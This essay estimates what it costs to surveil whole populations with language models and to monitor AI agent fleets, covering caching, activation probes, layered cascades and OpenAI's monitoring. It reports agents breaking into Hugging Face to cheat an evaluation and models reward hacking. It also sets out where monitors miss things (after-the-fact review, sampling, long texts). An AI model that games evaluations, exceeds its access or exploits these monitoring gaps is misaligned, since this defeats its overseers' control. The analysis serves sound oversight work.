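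Matching records between two datasets can cost far more than reading each record once, because any record in one could match any record in the other. Comparing 100 million anonymous accounts with 100 million named profiles means 10 quadrillion pairs. At 1,000 tokens a pair and 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $1 trillion. But an ordinary similarity search can first narrow each account to its ten most likely owners. The model then has a billion pairs to read, for about $100,000. The method can identify an account only if its true owner is among those ten.

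Linking can also reduce false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 0.1% of person-days, it raises about 10 million false alarms a month. If the operator acted only when the model had flagged the same person three times in a month, and errors were random, only about 1,400 innocent people a month would meet that threshold. The real number would be far higher, because a crime novelist or a nurse on a burns ward will set off the same alarm repeatedly. The rule would also miss anyone who gives themselves away only once.

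Most of this is already possible for selected people. A government that has the archive can learn almost everything about one person in it, even if reading the whole archive is too expensive. Once reading all of it is affordable, the government can also find people nobody had thought to look for.

### A poorer country

The cost per person is similar everywhere, but budgets vary. Ethiopia has roughly 130 million people and an annual output of around $1,000 per person. If Ethiopians write and speak as much as Americans, and text in Amharic and the country's other languages takes three times as many tokens as English, each person produces 57,000 tokens a day. Reading all of them at 10 cents per million tokens would cost about $270 million a year, more than it would cost to do the same for the far larger US population.

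Spending about $4 million in Ethiopia would take the same share of national output as spending $1 billion in the United States. At that budget, the threshold price is about 0.15 cents per million tokens, which would take nearly four years to reach if prices fell by a factor of 3 a year. A government that cared more about control could spend $100 million, which would raise the threshold to 3.7 cents, less than a year away at the same rate. Reading only what people write would cost at most $26 million now, and probably much less, because fewer Ethiopians than Americans own a phone.

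In a poor country, people may be the cheaper second stage of a cascade. If a reviewer earns $1 an hour, a two-minute check costs about 3 cents, while a second reading by a stronger model costs 5 cents. In the United States, the stronger model is 20 times cheaper than a human check. Labour was also less of an obstacle in poor countries to begin with, since human readers at $1 an hour would cost about 170 times as much as the model, compared with about 10,000 times for American readers.

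Small, rich countries can most easily afford to monitor everything their people say. Estonia has about 1.4 million people. If they talked as much as Americans and Estonian took twice as many tokens as English, 28 chips could process every word they said.

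## What it costs to monitor every action of an AI fleet

An AI fleet's monitoring overhead is the cost of monitoring its agents divided by the cost of running them. If the agents cost $100 million a year to run and $5 million to monitor, the overhead is 5%.

### Why cheaper inference may not reduce the overhead

Suppose the price of inference falls to a third for agents and monitors alike. For the same $105 million, the owner can run three times as many agents and monitor all of them, but the overhead is still 5%. It changes only if one cost falls faster than the other:

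overhead after t years = overhead today × (fa / fm)^t

Here fa and fm are the factors by which the costs of the agent and the monitor fall each year.

The price of always running the newest flagship model falls slowly, by a factor of 1.2 a year in Du's estimate, while the price of routine reading probably falls by a factor of about 3. If a model used for routine reading is good enough to monitor the flagship, a monitoring overhead of 5% drops to 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. If instead the agents do routine work on ever cheaper models, but only the newest flagship can spot their subtler misbehaviour, the overhead rises from 5% to 12.5% after one year and 31% after two.

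Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much easier it is to check work than to do it. A model doesn't need to be great at programming to detect that an agent has deleted a backup it wasn't asked to touch. But finding a deliberate flaw in a long change to a security program may require a model about as capable as the one that wrote the change.

Human checking raises the overhead in both cases. If the fleet triples while the owner's inference spending stays the same, people have three times as many alarms to check, unless the monitor's false positive rate falls. Checking that cost $1 million a year would then cost $3 million, which is three times as much relative to inference spending.

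### How many agents there could be

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate for Epoch AI how many agents the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run. They convert projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model.

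With today's most capable models, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so about 33 million to 167 million agents would cover those hours. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

These are estimates of capacity, and demand may not keep up. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Duane McMullen, a reader of the article, objects that current prices are a big assumption because prices have been halving every quarter. Falling prices would change the revenue estimate a great deal, but not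 the monitoring overhead if monitors get cheaper at the same rate.

A fleet of 33 million to 167 million agents would write 21 to 105 quadrillion tokens a year if each agent averaged 20 tokens a second, which is only an assumption. Americans write and say about 2.4 quadrillion a year. Having GPT-6 Luna read the agents' output once would cost $2 billion to $11 billion, well above the $1 billion budget used for a population. But if the agents ran on Claude Fable 5.2, writing the tokens would cost 400 times as much as having Luna read them, so monitoring would add only 0.25% to that cost.

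New hardware makes fleets grow quickly. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which a GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 ran 1.4. Per megawatt, the numbers were 61,400 and 2,600. NVIDIA claims up to a tenfold reduction in cost per token. An owner can run the monitors on the new chips too, so the monitoring overhead changes only if the chips speed up the agents' long sessions and the monitors' reading by different amounts.

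### The cost of reading the same history again

The 0.25% figure assumes that the monitor reads each token once. A monitor that checks an agent while it works usually has to read more, because it often can't interpret an action without knowing what came before. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the agent created it ten steps earlier but could be disastrous otherwise.

Take an agent that works through 100 steps. In each step it writes 500 tokens, such as a command, and receives 1,500 tokens back, such as the contents of a file. The full record is 200,000 tokens, and a monitor that reads it once at the end reads 200,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every step reads 2,000 tokens after the first step, 4,000 after the second and 200,000 after the last:

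2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens

That is 50.5 times as much. For a session of n steps, the multiple is (n + 1) / 2, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total amount of reading.

Caching removes most of this cost. Each step only adds to the end of an agent's history, so the stored results for earlier steps (the key-value cache) remain valid, and the chip has to process only the 2,000 new tokens. Of the 10.1 million tokens, 200,000 are new and 9.9 million come from the cache.

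The agent also depends on caching, because it has to process its whole history before each step. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the agent costs $5.58: $2.00 for the tokens it writes, $1.60 for reading new tokens and $1.98 for rereading its cached history. Without caching, it would cost about $83.

The next table compares ways of monitoring that agent, assuming each check produces a 50-token verdict. It excludes the cost of the monitor's instructions and any charges for storing text or for very long requests.

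| When the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost with GPT-6 Luna | Overhead | Cost with Claude Fable 5.2 | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 200,000 | $0.02 | 0.4% | $1.60 | 29% |
| Whole history every ten steps, cached | 1.1 million | $0.03 | 0.5% | $1.80 | 32% |
| Last five steps, at every step | 980,000 | $0.10 | 1.8% | $8.04 | 144% |
| Whole history at every step, cached | 10.1 million | $0.12 | 2.2% | $3.78 | 68% |
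| Whole history at every step, not cached | 10.1 million | $1.01 | 18% | $81.00 | 1,450% |

With Claude Fable 5.2, using a five-step window (third row) costs more than twice as much as rereading the whole history from the cache. The start of the window moves at every step, so the stored results no longer match and the model has to process the whole window again. Anthropic charges only a fortieth of the normal price for cached text, which makes the long history cheaper than the short window. OpenAI charges a tenth for GPT-6 Luna, and there the window is slightly cheaper.

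Caching works only if the next check comes before the stored results expire. GPT-6 Luna's expire after 30 minutes, so if an agent waits hours for a reply, its monitor would have to start again. Stored results also take up memory that the chip could use to serve other agents.

Rereading also makes published token counts hard to interpret. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes Artificial Analysis' benchmark for agents, counts cached text as input. By this count, the agent in the example uses about 10 million tokens, although its record contains only 200,000. If Meta's 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days include the same proportion of rereading, they may contain only about 1.5 trillion tokens of new text. Reading the new text once at $2.50 per million tokens would cost less than $4 million, compared with $184 million for the full count.

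### Checking before or after the action

Reading a session once at the end is the cheapest option in the table. Because the session is already finished, the reading can be delayed and run at the half-price batch rate, which lowers the overhead with Claude Fable 5.2 to 14%. The overhead also falls as sessions get longer. In a 200-step session, the agent costs $15.16 and one reading at the standard price costs $3.20, or 21% of the agent's cost.

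The drawback is that the harm may already have happened by the time the monitor checks. If the agent does something harmful at a random step, about 50 more steps pass on average before the monitor reads about it. Checking every ten steps reduces that average to 4.5 and, in this example, adds only three percentage points to the overhead. Occasional checks are therefore good value for an owner who mainly wants to stop a bad session early.

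To prevent the first harmful action, however, the monitor has to approve each step before it takes effect. Delay can then matter more than money. Two-second checks would add more than three minutes to the 100-step session. An owner could reserve these checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and review the rest later. If five evenly spaced steps needed approval, the monitor would cost $1.69 with caching, nine cents more than a single reading at the end. This works only if the owner can list the dangerous actions in advance.

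A review after agents finish their sessions can explain an incident but not prevent it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an example from July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

Sampling has the same weakness. Having Claude Fable 5.2 read a random tenth of the sessions after they end would cut the overhead from 29% to 2.9% and give a good estimate of how often the agents misbehave, but it would miss nine out of ten incidents.

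### How an activation probe works

A much cheaper way to check every token is to use the calculations that the agent's own model has already done. A language model processes a token in a series of layers. After each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

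score = σ(w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + wd × hd + b)

The h values are the activations, the w values and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations and adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low.

A probe needs little arithmetic because the model has already interpreted the text. Beam, a model from Reflection AI, uses about 23 billion weights to process a token, and a probe the company built for it has about 350,000, so the probe needs roughly a 66,000th of the model's arithmetic. A second model of the same size would have to process the text from scratch, which could double the cost, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

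Only someone with access to the model's activations can get this saving. A company that sells access to a closed model returns only text, so its customers have to rely on whatever probes it chooses to run. Companies that run an open-weight model on their own chips can build probes themselves. A probe works only on the model it was trained on, so each new model needs a new one.

For the same reason, probes do little to help a state surveil a population. No model has processed the texts two people send each other, so the state would have to pay to run a model on them before it could use a probe. Conversations with a chatbot are an exception, because the provider's model already processes them. Monitoring every token an AI agent processes can therefore be much cheaper than monitoring the same number of tokens from people.

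### How much probes catch

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. They generated the training examples with GPT-4o and took activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on six other collections of conversations, most of them real.

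The best probes ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time, about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion weights, while using about a millionth of the computation. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of low-stakes conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

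McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes are better as a first filter than as the only check. When they sent the 40% of conversations that the probe was least sure about to a trained 8-billion-parameter model, the combination performed as well as using that model on every conversation. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run also noticeably improved the probe.

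Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was long texts, where a probe that averages its scores over the whole text can miss a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. One such probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long texts. A design that learns which tokens to give more weight still missed 88% when trained only on short texts. The researchers selected a design that calculates a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest, which missed 3%. Training on long texts also solved the problem, but increased the cost of training 22-fold.

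This result matters for agents, whose histories quickly become long. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. It scored 2.6% on a weighted error score that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the cheaper Flash Lite. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, while Flash missed 14%. Error was lowest when the probe decided the clear cases and about 8% were sent to Flash. The version that cost a fiftieth as much as Flash must have sent about 2%, and it still made fewer errors than Flash alone. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

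Anthropic's probe from January 2026, part of a system called Constitutional Classifiers++, has a simpler design. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes it as calculating a weighted sum for each token, as in the formula above, and smoothing the scores over neighbouring tokens. A language model then acts as a more accurate second stage. Kramár and colleagues tested a similar design that Anthropic researchers had proposed in 2025, in which each new average is the mean of the latest token's score and the previous average. It missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long texts but wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless long texts. In a long text, the running average has many chances to cross the threshold by accident. The test used Gemini and only one kind of misuse, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's system works.

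Alfano and colleagues built the probe for Beam. The probe updates a small memory with each token, so it can take earlier parts of a session into account. They trained it on about a million labelled pieces of agents' sessions, each a single request, action or explanation. When they set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces in the test set, and Kimi K3, a large language model, detected 72.7%.

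That comparison somewhat overstates the probe's advantage. The probe wrongly flagged 10.8% of the harmless pieces, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. In deciding whether a session contained any harm, the two were nearly equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The labels for both training and testing also came from the same procedure, in which a language model answers a series of questions about each piece, so the probe, unlike Kimi K3, had learned this judge's standards. The probe's main advantage is that it can locate harm within a session while the agent is still working.

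False alarms were rarer on ordinary work. Of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. At that rate, the probe would raise 5,600 false alarms a day in a fleet running a million daily sessions. A small team couldn't investigate that many, but a second model could.

All of these studies except the first looked for people misusing a model. An owner worried about the agents themselves needs probes for different behaviour, and there is less evidence about those probes. Goodfire found a clear internal signal when models cheat on their tasks and built probes that detect it in real time. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would work against a model that deliberately tries to evade monitoring.

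A developer also has to decide in advance what each probe should look for and collect examples of it, whereas a language model needs only a written instruction. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking a model is a reasonable method when computing power is plentiful, but that probes can do substantially better with enough training data. When some computing power is available, it recommends combining the two by adding a question to the text and then applying the probe. This needs fewer examples than an ordinary probe but more computing power, because the model has to process the question as well.

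### What probes cost in practice

Probes cost more to run than their small amount of arithmetic suggests. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four Nvidia B300 chips for 64 users at once, holding back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four chips, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens, so each token cost about 5% more. Users waited about a tenth of a second longer for the first token. Most of the slowdown must come from moving data and coordinating the two programs, since the probe's arithmetic is negligible.

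With a fifth chip for the probe, output fell by only 0.6%. Alfano and colleagues highlight this figure, but the system needs 25% more hardware, and each token costs about 26% more if the fifth chip does nothing else. A large operator could probably spread that cost by using one chip to score tokens from many models. For a small operator, running the probe on the model's own chips is the better choice, and 5% is a realistic overhead.

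An owner may want hundreds of probes, one for each kind of misbehaviour. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) shows that this need not cost much more. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which translates activations into a large set of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Each monitor checks whether a few of these features are on or off and combines the results with simple logic, such as "the first or the second, but not the third". The average monitor uses 3.8 features and 3.5 logic gates.

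Running 1,000 of these monitors at once reduced a model's output by only 2 to 3% and left 99.8% of the key-value cache free for the model. Their accuracy averaged 80.5% over 24 tasks on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, which was only about one percentage point below probes that used all 16,000 features. At that accuracy, however, false alarms would far outnumber the rare real cases. The monitors could still be useful for sorting sessions by topic or deciding which ones to examine more closely.

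### How OpenAI's monitoring changed

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its most powerful model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, monitored 99.9% of the traffic from the company's internal coding agents. The model received everything an agent had seen and done, including its private reasoning. It reviewed each session after the session had ended, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The remaining 0.1% or less of traffic came mainly from unusual or local setups that the system did not yet cover.

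This corresponds to the first row of the earlier table, where the monitor costs about as much as the agent. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, the overhead would be 29%, or 14% at the batch rate. OpenAI's actual overhead could be lower, because it pays only the running cost of its own models. It could also be higher, because OpenAI ran several monitors over each session, including older models, and had the main one reason before answering. A company may tolerate that cost for its own programmers, but would find it much harder to justify for every customer's agents.

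The 99.9% figure is the share of activity the monitor covers, not the share of problematic actions it catches. OpenAI found that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with other cases. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the monitor misses little, since employees probably report mostly the obvious cases.

By October the company had moved to a cascade. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. Activation probes first score every token the model generates. A model-based reviewer comes next, then an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The stated aim is to let people intervene before an incident escalates, and a review after the session often comes too late for that. The company therefore probably made the change as much for speed as for cost.

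Monitoring has also spread beyond coding. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an earlier outside test, which found gaps in the system's coverage as it stood in July.

An owner has to compare the cost of monitoring with the costs of other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside training models to behave well, confining them to sealed environments and blocking dangerous actions. Spending on monitoring also pays for information about how models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring during training and use as one of three ways to get this information about its models, along with fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

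### What a layered system might cost

The next table gives a rough estimate of the overhead of such a system for the 100-step agent. It assumes that the probe adds 5% to the agent's running cost, as it did on a shared chip, and that the reviewer is Claude Fable 5.2, which reads a session once. The shares of sessions and the costs of the last two stages are invented. The table treats the two investigative layers as one.

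| Stage | Share of sessions | Cost per session checked | Average cost per session | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | $0.28 | $0.28 | 5.0% |
| Model-based reviewer | 5% | $1.60 | $0.08 | 1.4% |
| Investigative agent | 0.5% | $10 | $0.05 | 0.9% |
| Person | 0.01% | $20 | $0.002 | 0.04% |
| **Total** | | | **$0.41** | **7.4%** |

The total is about a quarter of the cost of having the strong model read every session once, and about a ninth of the cost of having it check every step. This setup also checks every token as the agent works, though with a weaker monitor. The probe accounts for two thirds of the total, even though it is supposed to be almost free, so the most useful saving would come from better software for running it. If an efficient shared scoring chip brought the probe's cost down to 1%, the total would fall to 3.4%.

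The human review in the last row adds almost nothing to the overhead, but the workload grows with the fleet. If 33 million agents each completed ten sessions a day, checking one session in 10,000 would mean 33,000 checks a day. Each check would take 40 minutes and cost $20 at $30 an hour, so the work would require 2,750 people working eight hours a day.

Monitoring can be expensive even if it adds only a small percentage to the cost of running agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. If all of that went to running agents, each percentage point of monitoring overhead would cost $400 million a year, more than it would cost to have GPT-6 Luna read everything Americans write and say. Much of the spending goes to other things, so the actual figure would be lower.

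## What else limits monitoring once reading is cheap

With unlimited free inference, a government could analyse every message, call and camera frame it holds. It still couldn't read messages it can't decrypt, watch cameras it isn't connected to, or open records that the law puts out of reach, and it would need people to check the alarms. The cost of inference is the limiting factor only for material that a government already holds, may lawfully analyse, and would read if reading it cost less.

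### Words that nobody records

Most of what people say leaves no record. Speech makes up about 17,000 of the 19,000 tokens that an average American produces each day. Mobile calls account for at most 3,800 of those spoken tokens, and the rest is mostly conversation between people in the same room.

End-to-end encryption also blocks access to some of the writing. The sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company that carries the message cannot read it. Nobody seems to publish the share of American messages that this protects. About half of the 36 messages a day in the central estimate are ordinary SMS or picture messages, which are not encrypted this way, and the table counts all the others as encrypted.

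| Stream | Tokens per person per day | Who could supply it | Effect of free inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation outside mobile calls | 13,200 | Nobody, without new microphones | Almost none |
| Mobile calls | 3,800 | Phone companies, if they recorded calls | Large, once someone records them |
| Email and social media posts | 1,000 | The companies that host them | Large |
| SMS and workplace chat | 430 | Phone companies and software companies | Large |
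| Encrypted messages | 370 | Only the people in the conversation | None |

Companies could therefore supply about 28% of what Americans write and say. Encryption removes only 2% of the total, but that 2% may matter far more than a typical 2%, because people with something to hide have the most reason to use an encrypted app.

Encryption is a firm limit on monitoring only where the government tolerates it. A government can sometimes get around it by seizing a phone, recruiting someone in a group chat or putting scanning software on the device. It can also make companies help. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, notes that China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires internet providers to give the authorities technical interfaces and decryption support. India requires large messaging services to be able to identify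 who first sent a message when a court or other competent authority orders it, without disclosing the message's content.

Cameras pose a different problem, because shops, landlords and homeowners own so many of them. If connecting a camera to a national system cost just $50, connecting 100 million would cost $5 billion. That is more than twice the yearly cost of running a cheap model on a small frame from each camera every ten seconds. Storing the latest 30 days of frames would cost less, about $310 million a year at 50 kilobytes a frame and two cents per gigabyte per month.

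Dwarkesh argues that once mass surveillance is technically possible, only a political expectation prevents it. He may be right about data that companies already hold, which is mainly what he has in mind, but he doesn't account for information that no company holds.

The owner of an AI fleet has an easier task, since the agents' text is usually on the owner's own servers. The model's developer may not have the same access. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt. But according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot intervene.

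### What American agencies can buy

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution restricts government searches, but the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people lose much of that protection for records they hand to a third party, such as a bank or phone company. A federal appeals court later ruled, in 2010, that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails, and the Supreme Court extended protection to phone location records in *Carpenter* in 2018. Dwarkesh's claim that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with banks, phone companies or email providers is therefore too broad. Federal statutes also restrict what phone and internet companies may give the government.

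Agencies can avoid many of these rules by buying data. Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that they can buy location histories, purchase histories and demographic details in bulk from commercial data brokers. Civil liberties groups say this violates the Fourth Amendment, but the government has argued that it breaks no law. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require agencies to get a warrant before buying such data. The bill passed the House in 2024 but did not advance in the Senate.

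Agencies also pass data to one another. Immigration and Customs Enforcement receives taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger information from the Transportation Security Administration.

The cost of analysis may well be what limits the use of data like this. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists told Nazzaro that the limit used to be collection and is now analysis. If inference were free, an agency could combine purchased records into a profile of every person in them without court approval. But these records are mostly locations, payments and personal details, which contain far fewer tokens than people's conversations. A 2,000-token profile of every American would total 684 billion tokens, which GPT-6 Luna could read for about $68,000. At that price, an agency that isn't doing this is probably held back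 by something else, such as poor data, old software or caution about the law.

### The European dispute over private messages

In the European Union, the main obstacle to reading private messages is legal. An interim regulation adopted in July 2026 lets companies voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the regulation runs until April 3, 2028, and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan messages under it.

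The EU's institutions are negotiating permanent rules, widely known as Chat Control, and disagree about what companies may look for and whose messages they may search. According to a German diplomatic cable from November, at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. The Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, says the approval would come from a judge.

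The choice matters a good deal for language models. Hash matching already finds known images cheaply without a language model, but software has to follow the meaning of a conversation to detect grooming. Cheaper models could lead companies to read many more conversations if the nine governments prevail, whereas even free inference would hardly change what companies are allowed to do with private messages if the Parliament does.

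Whether scanning should cover encrypted messages is also still in dispute. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included them, but negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude them by June 2026. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the Irish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, has since proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before encrypting it. The inference would then run on the user's phone at their expense, so the price per token would matter even less to whoever wanted the scanning done.

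Supporters of voluntary scanning say it finds abuse that would otherwise continue. A coalition of child rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for scanning that covers the detection of grooming. In the cable, the Commission's representative says that legal uncertainty keeps some providers from searching at scale across the EU. If so, legal uncertainty limits those providers more than cost does, although the Commission has an interest in saying this because it wants permanent rules.

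Opponents object mainly to searching people who aren't under suspicion. The president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful because companies do it voluntarily. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. A possible deal would combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders, which require companies to search. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft calls this ridiculous because it would give the Parliament's opponents what they want and more.

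The negotiators plan to finish on December 8, 2026, but Reuter considers that far from certain. If they fail, the interim regulation stays in force.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also refuse to let governments use their models for surveillance. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

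Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He has said Congress should update the law, which would make private restrictions of this kind less important.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations, and it denied wanting to spy on Americans. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Amodei, said the Pentagon was not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. Dwarkesh, who supports Anthropic's restrictions, still thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have just taken its business elsewhere, because an army cannot depend on technology that a private company might switch off.

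On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. A few days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

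Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company due process. She struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors, and one designation. She wrote that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

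On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

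Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settles whether an agency may use a model to analyse purchased data about millions of Americans.

Anthropic's restriction was also weaker in practice than the dispute might suggest. Judge Lin found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks broke down. After a public backlash, OpenAI added a clause saying that its systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans.

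Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, welcomes the deal but says it is too early to declare victory. The contract also covers the analysis of commercially available data, and for now OpenAI will not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. But the contract doesn't apply to other agencies, such as the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The essay places more trust in technical safeguards, which need not be perfect because surveillance on this scale requires so many requests. That argument is good as long as OpenAI can see the requests. If a model read 10 billion messages a day, one at a time, a safeguard that noticed only one request in a million would still notice about 10,000 a day.

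A government can avoid such safeguards by running an open-weight model on its own chips. Dwarkesh expects that by 2028 at the latest, open models will match the best closed models of early 2027, so a company's refusal might delay surveillance by only a year or so. It may not delay routine reading at all, since small open-weight models can already do much of it. Refusal has more effect on tasks that need the strongest models. It would have even more effect if it came from phone companies, email hosts and data brokers, because nobody can download a substitute for their data.

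### Chips and power

A buyer who wants a million tokens can have them at the list price. A buyer who wants all of America's camera footage read may find that too few chips are for sale. Dwarkesh's assumptions imply this rate of reading:

100 million cameras × 0.1 frames per second × 1,000 tokens = 10 billion tokens per second

That is about twice as many tokens as all AI providers were processing in early 2026, according to an Exponential View estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). But the providers probably processed most of their tokens with larger models than a camera system needs.

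Epoch AI's calculations imply that reading 10 billion tokens a second would take roughly 138,000 chips. The calculations assume Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that applies 32 billion of its trillion weights to each token, running on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which come in racks of 72. At full theoretical speed, a rack reads 8,000 tokens in a millisecond, or 8 million a second. Epoch AI found that real systems achieve about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed, which reduces the rate to 5.2 million tokens a second per rack. At that rate, reading 10 billion tokens a second would take about 1,900 racks.

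The power needed can be estimated by treating one GB200 as about two and a half H100s, which makes the total equivalent to 350,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists OpenAI as having the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the cameras would need about 390 megawatts. Epoch AI also describes the largest known AI data centre, which has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power and capital costs of $35 billion. At that data centre's ratio, the cameras would need about 540 megawatts, and a data centre half as large would cost about $17 billion to build.

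The next table applies the same method to other tasks. The last column compares each with all the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, counting each GB300 rack as 1.5 GB200 racks. The figures cover reading only.

| Task | Tokens per second | GB200 chips | Power (megawatts) | Share of racks sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Americans write and say, already transcribed | 75 million | 1,000 | 3 to 4 | 0.02% |
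| Cameras, 70 tokens every ten seconds | 700 million | 9,700 | 27 to 38 | 0.2% |
| Cameras, 1,000 tokens every ten seconds | 10 billion | 138,000 | 390 to 540 | 3.3% |
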